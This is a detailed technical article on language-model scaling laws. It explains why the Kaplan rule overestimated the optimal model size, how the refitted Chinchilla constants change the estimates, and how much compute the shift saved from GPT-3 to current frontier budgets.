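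The remaining fault was in the optimiser settings. At 524,000 tokens per batch, the best small models received only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues did 642 more training runs to find good settings for each model size. Their batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024 as the models grew. Small batches also needed a different value of β₂, which controls how much the optimiser smooths its record of past gradients.

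The tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the settings toward the Chinchilla rule. Porian and colleagues checked this by estimating the losses with ideal settings at other ratios. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, and away from the Kaplan value. They tuned only on RefinedWeb, but the same settings brought the exponent close to 0.5 on OpenWebText2.

To explain the 0.73 exponent, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but brought back the other two faults, and got 0.717. So the batch-size correction by Kaplan and colleagues had worked, and the remaining faults were the uncounted last layer and the long warmup. Pearce and Song got a similar number from the counting error alone, but their simulation included far smaller models, where that error is largest. The share of each cause depends on the range of model sizes and the order of the corrections.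 In both accounts, the high exponent came from small models.

### Learning-rate decay

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues spread this decay over about 130 billion tokens, even when they measured the loss much earlier. After 5 billion tokens, the learning rate had therefore hardly begun to fall, and the loss was higher than a run planned for 5 billion tokens would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs look worse than they were and contributed to the advice to favour larger models.

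Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best allocation. Porian and colleagues tested whether it does. In the Kaplan set-up, the best runs never exceeded 10 billion tokens, so the learning rate had decayed by less than 1.5%. Giving every run its own schedule roughly doubled the compute the experiment used and moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Their final experiment used no decay and still gave about 0.5, so matched decay is neither sufficient nor necessary for the Chinchilla exponent. It does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so developers still have good reason to use it.

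Pearce and Song found a similar result in their tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 without learning-rate decay, 0.46 with one schedule per model, and 0.49 with a separate schedule for each of six training lengths.

*Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the Kaplan result to early measurements on models that had not converged. The experiments by Porian and colleagues make this unlikely to be the main cause, because they too took measurements partway through their runs, with a constant learning rate. The explanation is partly right, since warmup affects early training, but the problem was a fixed warmup that was far too long for small models. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to model size, which is a better-supported explanation. Most of their models had over 500 million parameters, while many of the Kaplan models had fewer than 100 million.

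### How well the Chinchilla exponent holds

Explaining the Kaplan error does not by itself prove the Chinchilla rule. The new runs by Porian and colleagues support the rule better because they did not use the Chinchilla loss function. At Chinchilla's compute budget, their final fit gives a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size, though this extrapolates compute by a factor of about 23,000. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on two other datasets and found exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the original guidance is robust.

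Porian and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a higher exponent, 0.578, on OpenWebText2 and credited the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues instead suspect repeated data, since the dataset is small for the compute DeepSeek used. An exponent of 0.58 would make the Kaplan rule less wasteful at large budgets, but it is still much closer to Chinchilla's 0.5 than to Kaplan's 0.73.

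### A pair of models at 10²¹ FLOP

The cleanest way to compare the rules is to train one model by each with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues did this once, at 10²¹ FLOP. The Kaplan rule, as they read it, gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and their own first method gave 2.86 billion. They trained models with 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Both models had the same ratio of depth to width, a batch size of 0.5 million tokens and the same learning rate, which fell by a factor of ten over the run. C = 6ND implies about 35 billion training tokens for the larger model and 60 billion for the smaller.

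Hoffmann and colleagues plot the two losses but do not convert the difference into compute. The saving at this budget, measured against the ideal model size, is only 1.3× to 1.8× according to the gain function, depending on how one reads the Kaplan budget. For the two models they trained, the loss function gives a gap of 0.022 nats with the published constants, equivalent to a 1.24× saving, and 0.009 nats with the refitted constants, equivalent to 1.11×.

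Such gaps are small enough for chance to matter. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Porian and colleagues found much less variation on RefinedWeb, about 0.002 nats at low losses, so one pair of runs may well be enough to find the better model. But one pair cannot establish the size of the saving, and a comparison at one budget doesn't show how the saving grows with the budget.

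### Chinchilla against Gopher

The other comparison is much larger. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla against Gopher, a model four times its size with about the same training compute, on a wide range of tasks:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average over 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
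| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did worse on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also had lower prediction error on every part of the Pile, a large collection of different kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution about the Pile result, because Chinchilla's training data was over four times as large and so more likely to include some of the test passages. They put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they were less concerned about this overlap.

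This is good evidence that a smaller model with more data was the better use of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. But Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and mix of data, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the optimiser separately and found that AdamW gave better models than Adam whatever the learning-rate schedule. Some of Chinchilla's lead therefore comes from these changes, but two runs are not enough to show how much.

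Gopher also did not follow the Kaplan rule. For its budget, the rule calls for about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, or 485 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens if one halves the budget first. Gopher's size was closer to the Chinchilla optimum than either. After adjusting for the slightly different budgets of Gopher and Chinchilla, the loss function gives a compute saving between them of 3.3× with the published constants and 2.0× with the refitted ones. Against a model that followed the Kaplan formula, the published constants give a saving of 7× to 14×. The Gopher comparison can loosely support the smaller figures, but it cannot test the larger ones.

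Megatron-Turing NLG was closer to the Kaplan rule. It had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, using about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. For that compute, the rule with a halved budget gives about 650 billion parameters. Chinchilla used about 30% less compute and scored slightly higher on LAMBADA (77.4% to 76.6%) and HellaSwag (80.8% to 80.2%), clearly higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (83.7% to 78.2%), and slightly lower on PIQA (81.8% to 82.0%). Different developers trained the two models on different data, so this comparison is even less controlled than the one with Gopher.

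These test scores don't measure how much compute Chinchilla saves. Converting its 7.6-point lead on MMLU into a compute-equivalent gain would require a series of models built like Gopher, to show how much more compute such a model needs to reach 67.6%.

### A correction, and where it remains untested

The evidence favours treating the gain as the correction of a bad extrapolation. Chinchilla scaling needed no new kind of network or optimiser, and a developer in 2020 could have trained a smaller model on more text if anyone had known it was better. But finding this out took several hundred training runs.

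The Kaplan rule was flawed even within the range where it was fitted. Where it gave nearly the right model size, its exponent still partly reflected poor training of the smallest models and a count that left out the last layer. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at their smallest compute budgets. All three faults fade with scale, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup takes up less of the run, and the optimiser settings matter less. Kaplan and colleagues therefore extrapolated a trend that large models would not have shown.

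Their curve of loss against compute showed little sign of these problems. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, poor training made the loss too high, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made the compute look too low, and the two errors almost cancelled. The resulting curve closely overlapped the one from the fully corrected experiment, even though the best model sizes were quite different.

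There is little direct evidence of how much compute the shift saves. Hoffmann and colleagues ran fixed-budget experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters, about as large as the Kaplan rule would prescribe at their top budget of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They acknowledge that they trained no comparable pair of models between that budget and Gopher's, and none of these studies compares the two rules above about 10²⁴ FLOP.

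## Published estimates and why they disagree

Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers have calculated the saving from fitted formulas. The March 2024 preprint of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) estimates in an appendix that the saving is 1.75× for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4× for models on the scale of PaLM. The NeurIPS version, from later that year, lowers these estimates to 1.25× and 1.6×. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 3.7× for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

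Ho and colleagues describe their method in the same words in both versions. They defined a loss function for each scaling law and found the lowest loss possible under that law at each compute budget. They calculated how much compute it takes under the Chinchilla law to match the lowest loss under the Kaplan law. They stopped at PaLM because Google probably trained it before the Chinchilla results were known, while OpenAI probably had a better understanding of scaling by the time it trained GPT-4.

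The preprint's 4× is close to the 3.7× of Gundlach and colleagues, but the two estimates don't confirm each other because they apply to very different budgets. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value of a trend line through the training budgets of notable models. Many developers were far above the line. GPT-3 had used 24 times that amount in 2020, and PaLM about 190 times in 2022. Since the gain grows with the budget, two consistent calculations would give quite different numbers at these two scales.

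The estimates disagree mainly because they use different values for the constants in the Chinchilla loss function and compare Chinchilla with different versions of the Kaplan method.

### Two mistakes in the published constants

Besiroglu and colleagues took the data for their refit from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot represents one run, with its position showing the model's size and compute and its colour showing the loss. They read the positions and colours from the image file and got 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five outliers from the fit.

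They found two mistakes. The first is a rounding error. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but a comment in the source file of their paper has 0.2849. β is an exponent on a very large number, so even this small difference matters. For 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty about 13% too large.

The second mistake was in the fitting code, which averaged the formula's errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out. The early stop also explains why the Chinchilla paper's confidence interval for the exponent of the best model size is so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues had been suspicious of that interval because it would have taken about 600,000 training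 runs to get one so narrow.

| Constant | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refitted | Standard error of refitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

E and β each changed by about four standard errors, while the changes in the other three constants are small enough to be due to chance. Undoing the rounding closes most of the gap in how well the two formulas fit the data. The remaining gap is still far too large to be due to chance, and it matters more for extrapolation than for the runs themselves.

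### Why the published constants inflate the gain

The published β is too low, so the data penalty shrinks too slowly as tokens are added. At large budgets the formula therefore still shows a big data penalty, and it favours a smaller model with more text. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the three sets of constants give:

| | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
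| Published constants, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted constants | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Besiroglu and colleagues quote about 70 tokens per parameter for the published fit. The ratio depends on rounding and rises slowly with the budget, but it is always far from 20 at this scale.

The difference comes from how much more training data would have helped Chinchilla under each set of constants. Suppose DeepMind had made the model 1% smaller and trained it on 1% more tokens. Under every set, the size penalty would have risen by about 0.0003 nats. With the refitted constants, the data penalty would have fallen by almost exactly the same amount, so Chinchilla was already at the optimum. With the published constants, it would have fallen by nearly 0.0005 nats, so the change would have lowered the loss.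 The published constants, which are rounded, imply that Chinchilla was more than twice the best size and that DeepMind could have matched its loss with about a sixth less compute. Few people would accept that conclusion, but any gain calculated from these constants depends on it.

The choice of constants affects the gain mainly through the oversize factor k. If the formula puts the best size too low, every older model looks more oversized than it was. GPT-3 is 7.1 times the best size with the rounded constants and 3.3 times with the refitted ones. A given k requires slightly more compute with the refitted constants, but this effect is small compared with the halving of k.

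The 3.7× figure uses the rounded constants. At the same budget, the unrounded constants give 3.0× and the refitted constants give 2.4×.

### How far to trust the refitted constants

The standard error of B is more than half its value, but errors in B and β largely offset each other within the range of the data, since a larger B with a larger β gives much the same penalty. The best model size is therefore better determined than either constant alone, though still uncertain at large budgets. If the best size that the refitted constants give for GPT-3's budget is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, GPT-3's waste would be between 1.2× and 2.4×, instead of 1.6×.

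*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* examines another weak point, the model sizes used in the fit. The Chinchilla paper lists parameter counts and layer dimensions for 50 models. A standard formula for calculating parameters from dimensions gives results that differ from all 50 listed counts, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A variant that counts five blocks of attention weights instead of four reproduces 44 of the listed counts, but nobody outside DeepMind can tell which counts are right.

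The choice among the three sets of counts hardly matters. When the study refitted the loss function with each set, using the code that Besiroglu and colleagues had released, the five constants barely changed and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. An error of 15% in the best model size would change the estimate of GPT-3's waste only to about 1.5× or 1.9×.

The study then deliberately altered the parameter counts to test how robust the result was. Multiplying every count by the same number changed A but not the exponents, so the best ratio shifted but stayed constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count affected the result more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Shifts of up to about 40 million parameters in either direction gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near its refitted value, the exponent for the best N would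 then range from roughly 0.65 down to 0.43. Subtracting parameters raises the exponent towards Kaplan's 0.73, much as leaving out the embeddings did in the original Kaplan experiments.

These tests support the refitted constants, not the published ones, even though the study presents its result as a confirmation of Chinchilla. The published loss function does not reproduce the 20-to-1 ratio that the study finds to be stable. The study also reuses the original training runs, so it cannot detect a problem with the data or the training setup.

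A fit of this kind also needs runs with a wide range of tokens per parameter. If N and D rise together in all the runs, the fit cannot separate the size penalty from the data penalty. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares fits of the Chinchilla formula to a design where N and D rise together and one where they do not. On Wikipedia text, A was 4.26 million with the first design and 239 with the second. A and α can compensate for each other within the tested range, but far outside it the two fitted formulas would give different predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the ratio widely, which is a good reason to trust their data more than their constants, but their data are sparse at the very low ratios that the Kaplan rule prescribes for large budgets.

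### Two versions of the Kaplan method

The constants cannot explain the whole disagreement. With the rounded constants, Gundlach and colleagues' gain function gives 26× at PaLM's budget, while the preprint by Ho and colleagues gives 4×. Gundlach and colleagues call the two calculations similar, but each starts from a different part of the Kaplan paper.

Gundlach and colleagues use the Kaplan rule itself, which Kaplan and colleagues derived from learning curves, records of how the loss falls during training. Ho and colleagues write that they minimised a loss function L(N, D), and the Kaplan paper has one of those too:

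L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Its fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. Kaplan and colleagues used this formula to study overfitting, not to divide a compute budget. They trained models on datasets of limited size until the test loss stopped improving, so D is the amount of distinct text, which a model could read many times.

One can use it that way all the same, by treating D as the number of tokens processed and setting C = 6ND. The lowest loss for a given budget then comes where

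N^(1 + α_N/α_D) = (α_N/α_D) × N_c^(α_N/α_D) × C/(6D_c)

so the best N grows as C^(α_D/(α_N+α_D)), or C^0.575. That is much closer to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.5 than to 0.73. The Kaplan paper therefore contains two answers to the allocation question, and they diverge quickly:

| Budget | N and D from the Kaplan loss function | Tokens per parameter | N and D from the Kaplan rule | Tokens per parameter |
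|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3.15 × 10²³ FLOP) | 171 billion, 308 billion | 1.8 | 518 billion, 101 billion | 0.20 |
| PaLM (2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 566 billion, 745 billion | 1.3 | 2.4 trillion, 178 billion | 0.08 |

Ho and colleagues do not clearly describe how they compare the two scaling laws. Read literally, their description compares the lowest loss from the Kaplan function with the lowest loss from the Chinchilla function. But each group fitted its function to its own text and tokenization, so the absolute losses are not comparable. At GPT-3's budget, the Kaplan function gives a minimum of 1.66 nats, which is below the published Chinchilla floor of 1.69, so no amount of compute could match it under the Chinchilla law and the gain would be undefined. Presumably Ho and colleagues instead took the model size (N) and number of training tokens (D) from the Kaplan function and calculated the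 loss with the Chinchilla function.

That reading comes close to reproducing their figures. Taking 2 × 10²¹ FLOP as GPT-2's scale, the calculation gives:

| | GPT-2 scale | PaLM scale |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | 1.75× | 4× |
| Recalculated with the published constants, rounded | 1.7× | 3.8× |
| NeurIPS version | 1.25× | 1.6× |
| Recalculated with the refitted constants | 1.3× | 1.8× |

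The unrounded constants give 1.5× and 3.0×, so the preprint probably used the rounded ones.

### Why the estimate fell

In the appendix to the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give no reason for the lower figures. The most likely reason is that they switched to the refitted constants, which is consistent with Besiroglu and colleagues publishing their replication in April 2024, a month after the preprint. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked on both papers. When they and their co-authors announced the replication, they wrote that many results that relied on the published constants might need revision, including some from Epoch AI, the research institute where they worked. The examples they listed did not include the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

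The recalculation supports this explanation, because changing only the constants moves the result from near the preprint's figures to near the later ones. However, the conference version gives 1.6× at PaLM's scale, while the recalculation gives 1.8× there and 1.6× at GPT-3's budget. Small differences in method could easily account for that mismatch. The explanation is still an inference, but no other change in the text would explain a fall from 4× to 1.6×.

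The gain also grows less steeply in the later estimate, which rises by less than a third between the two scales, while the preprint's figure more than doubles. Measured against the Kaplan rule, the gain under the refitted constants still grows strongly, from 1.6× at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to 11× at PaLM's budget. A developer who minimised the Kaplan loss function would make a large error that grows slowly with compute, because the function has nearly the right exponent but gives far too few tokens per parameter. The error from following the Kaplan rule starts small and grows fast.

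### Was practice close to the Kaplan rule?

Ho and colleagues remark in both versions that GPT-3 and PaLM used about 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, "close to what the Kaplan scaling laws recommend". They take this as a sign that the Kaplan laws roughly described practice at the time. The loss function they seem to have used supports the remark. It gives 171 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute budget and 566 billion for PaLM's, close to the models' actual sizes of 175 billion and 540 billion.

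The remark is wrong about the rule that most people mean by "Kaplan scaling". GPT-3 was trained on about nine times as many tokens per parameter as that rule prescribes, and PaLM on about nineteen times as many. Halving the budget first, as Hoffmann and colleagues evidently did, narrows the gap for GPT-3 to a factor of about three.

The agreement with the loss function may also be partly luck. Even the smallest GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, though the function implies only about 1.5 billion, so OpenAI was not using it to divide each model's compute budget between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious than Ho and colleagues on this point. They say it is unclear which recipe many developers followed, and that their figure is not causal evidence of what developers' change in practice achieved.

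### GPT-3's budget worked four ways

GPT-3 is a good test case because its size and token count are public and OpenAI trained it well before the Chinchilla paper. Its training compute was 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The first step is to find the best split of that budget between parameters and tokens. The rounded published constants give 24.5 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, while the refitted constants give 53 billion and 990 billion.

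The second step is to choose the reference model, either GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it or the 518-billion-parameter model that the Kaplan rule prescribes. Dividing the chosen model's size by the best size gives k.

The third step is to convert k into extra loss. For GPT-3 as trained and the refitted constants, k is 175/53, or 3.3. A model 3.3 times too large has a size penalty 34% below its value in the best model and a data penalty 55% above it. In the best model, these penalties make up 51.3% and 48.7% of the reducible loss, so the new total is

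0.513 × 0.660 + 0.487 × 1.548 = 1.093

times the minimum. The last step is to convert the extra loss into compute, by raising 1.093 to the power (α+β)/(αβ), which is 5.61 for the refitted constants. The result is 1.64. A developer who divided the budget well could have reached GPT-3's loss with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 40% less than OpenAI used.

| Reference method | Constants | k | Reducible loss relative to the minimum | Compute wasted |
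|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | Published | 7.1 | 1.182 | 3.0× |
| GPT-3 as trained | Refitted | 3.3 | 1.093 | 1.6× |
| Kaplan rule as written | Published | 21.1 | 1.448 | 11× |
| Kaplan rule as written | Refitted | 9.8 | 1.354 | 5.5× |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost seven, although they all use the same budget and loss formula. Changing the formula's constants changes the result by a factor of about two, while changing the reference method changes it by a factor of three to four. At this budget, the choice of reference method therefore matters more than the choice of fit. Many people comparing these estimates miss this because both reference methods are called Kaplan.

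Some intermediate answers are also defensible. The unrounded published constants give 2.4× for GPT-3 as trained and 8.4× for the Kaplan rule as written. Halving the budget before applying the rule gives about 312 billion parameters, and the waste is then 5.8× with the published constants and 2.9× with the refitted ones.

With the refitted constants, which are better supported, the right reference method depends on the question. To estimate how much compute developers saved when they changed their practice, the reference should be what they did before, which gives 1.6× for GPT-3 and 1.7× for PaLM. The NeurIPS figure of 1.6× is therefore about right as a description of practice, even though Ho and colleagues got it from a formula. To estimate how much extra compute the written advice would have required, the reference should be the rule itself, which gives a much larger and less certain number.

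The 5.5× estimate is less certain because Besiroglu and colleagues left out five outliers. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models among them had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, but the Kaplan rule would give a model with GPT-3's budget only 0.2, well below that threshold. If large models trained on very little text really do have such high losses, the formula underestimates the loss of models trained by the Kaplan rule, and the true waste would exceed 5.5×. If something went wrong in those runs, they give no evidence either way.

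## What the gain is worth at current frontier budgets

GPT-3 and PaLM used little compute by present standards. The largest known training run is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of training runs. That is nearly 1,600 times GPT-3's budget and about 200 times PaLM's. Epoch AI had apparently found no larger run by July 2026, since its overview gave this figure alongside data from that month. Newer models may well have used more compute without their developers disclosing it. The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that the estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

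Part of the 5 × 10²⁶ went into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That ratio doesn't give the share of Grok 4's compute that went to reinforcement learning, and other evidence narrows it only loosely. xAI indicated at the launch that both models had the same amount of pre-training. Epoch AI listed Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ in a mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Together, these would leave less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute for reinforcement learning.

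A rougher calculation, which supposes that both stages used the same chips for equally long, gives reinforcement learning a larger share. In a comparison of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning would account for a third of the total compute. The formula C ≈ 6ND covers only pre-training, so the budget to divide between model size and data is probably between 3.3 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the full 5 × 10²⁶ overstates the gain, but the choice of constants affects it more.

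### The Kaplan rule at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The rule and the two sets of constants give three very different models for this budget:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 112 trillion | 0.74 trillion | 0.007 |
| Best split, published constants | 0.68 trillion | 122 trillion | 178 |
| Best split, refitted constants | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 15.5 |

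With the published constants, the Kaplan model is 164 times too large and its reducible loss is 2.37 times the minimum. With the refitted constants, it is 48 times too large and its reducible loss is 2.15 times the minimum. Raising these loss ratios to the powers that convert loss into compute (6.51 and 5.61, respectively) gives gains of 274× and 73×. If only 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into pre-training, the gains drop to about 230× and 62×. For the full 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, halving the budget before applying the rule, as Hoffmann and colleagues evidently did, reduces the gains to 118× and 30×.

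| Budget (FLOP) | Gain, published constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 130× | 39× |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 274× | 73× |
| 10²⁷ | 380× | 96× |

With the refitted constants, the Kaplan model's reducible loss would be 0.101 nats and the best model's 0.047. The difference of 0.054 nats corresponds to a factor of 73 in compute because so little reducible loss is left at this scale. The standard error of the loss floor E is 0.03 nats, more than half of the best model's reducible loss, so nobody can say with much confidence how the loss behaves this close to the floor.

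The published constants imply, more oddly, that a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, divided well between parameters and data, would match the Kaplan run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Google had already used more than 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM in 2022.

### Why nobody would have built this model

Before starting, a developer would notice how impractical the Kaplan model is to train, store and run. It would use almost 200 times PaLM's compute and slightly less text (742 billion tokens against 780 billion). Storing its parameters at two bytes each would take about 225 terabytes. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, so each token would take 48 times as much compute as one from the best model under the refitted constants.

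Kaplan and colleagues did not recommend such a run either. Its budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 580 times the budget by which they expected their scaling laws to fail.

Ho and colleagues stopped at PaLM because OpenAI probably knew better scaling laws by the time it trained GPT-4. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that budget, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 11 trillion parameters trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, and the gain would be 64× with the published constants or 22× with the refitted ones. Those factors count as savings only if OpenAI would otherwise have trained that 11-trillion-parameter model.

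Their reason applies with more force at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because testing an allocation rule takes a smaller share of the compute as training runs grow. A hundred runs at the top fixed budget of the Chinchilla experiments would use less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. A developer would have good reason to do them before the full run, and the error in the Kaplan exponent was large enough to show up in them. Nobody can verify Ho and colleagues' judgment about what developers would have done, but the alternative is that every large developer would have kept trusting a 2020 extrapolation while budgets grew more than a thousandfold.

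The formula is also least reliable here. The Kaplan model's ratio of tokens to parameters would be about a sixtieth of 0.4, the level below which Besiroglu and colleagues had already excluded five runs as outliers. The 73× figure comes from applying the written Kaplan rule literally at a budget that Kaplan and colleagues had excluded, and is not an estimate of compute that anyone saved.

### Milder reference methods

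A more believable reference is a developer who never heard of Chinchilla and kept dividing compute as laboratories did from 2020 to 2022, with one or two tokens per parameter. The gain is easy to work out for any fixed ratio. Since C = 6ND, a developer who always uses r tokens per parameter trains a model with N = √(C/6r). If the best ratio at that budget is r*, the oversize factor is

k = √(r*/r)

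With the refitted constants, r* is 15.5 tokens per parameter at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model trained at GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 would be √(15.5/1.7), or 3.0, times too large. The table also includes a developer who minimises the Kaplan loss function, which Ho and colleagues seem to have used, and one who trains on 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size, as OpenAI did for all eight GPT-3 models.

| Reference method at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens | Gain, published constants | Gain, refitted constants |
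|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens at every size | 278 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 1,300× | 395× |
| Kaplan rule as written | 112 trillion | 0.74 trillion | 274× | 73× |
| Kaplan rule, budget halved first | 68 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 118× | 30× |
| Kaplan loss function | 11.9 trillion | 7.0 trillion | 8.5× | 2.5× |
| 1 token per parameter | 9.1 trillion | 9.1 trillion | 6.1× | 1.9× |
| 1.7 tokens per parameter (GPT-3) | 7.0 trillion | 11.9 trillion | 4.4× | 1.5× |
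| 2 tokens per parameter | 6.5 trillion | 12.9 trillion | 4.0× | 1.4× |

The first row shows that past practice alone does not settle the matter. Several developers did hold the token count near 300 billion for a while, but extending that habit to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives an even less plausible model than the Kaplan rule does, and PaLM had already used more tokens. Continuing the trend from GPT-3 to PaLM instead gives 9.4 trillion parameters, 0.94 tokens per parameter and a gain of 2.0× with the refitted constants. Two models make a weak trend, but the result agrees with those from the fixed ratios.

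The better-supported constants and a plausible reference therefore give a gain between 1.4× and 2.5×. This gain hardly depends on the budget. At GPT-3's own budget, using GPT-3's ratio takes 1.6× as much compute as using the best ratio, and at a budget 1,600 times larger it takes 1.5× as much. The best ratio is almost constant under the refitted constants, so a developer who keeps a fixed ratio wastes nearly the same share of compute at every scale. Under the published constants, the best ratio rises from 87 tokens per parameter at GPT-3's budget to 178 at the larger one, and the gain from abandoning GPT-3's ratio seems to grow from 3.0× to 4.4×.

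Even these references assume that a developer would have trained a dense model of 6 to 12 trillion parameters. That is also doubtful, because such a model would be expensive to run. A developer who chose a smaller model for that reason would have moved toward the Chinchilla ratio without knowing the rule.

### How developers divide compute now

Most open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Where a developer has published a model's parameter count, N, dividing Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, C, by 6N gives the number of training tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports 2 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 2 models and 15 trillion for Llama 3. The Gemma figure comes from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The last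 column shows each model's training compute divided by the least compute that could reach the same loss, according to the refitted constants.

| Dense model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 1.9× |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 | 3.3× |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 5.5× |
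| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 1.7× |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 254 | 1.9× |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 340 billion | 8.8 trillion | 26 | 1.02× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.07× |

Gemma 7B was trained on 857 tokens per parameter, about 43 times the rule of thumb of 20. Roberts and colleagues mistakenly describe ratios such as this one as multiples of the recommended ratio.

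The two largest models are close to the Chinchilla optimum, and the smaller ones were trained on far more text than is optimal for their size. Meta trained all three Llama 3 sizes on about the same amount of text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but the amount now suits the largest model instead of the smallest.

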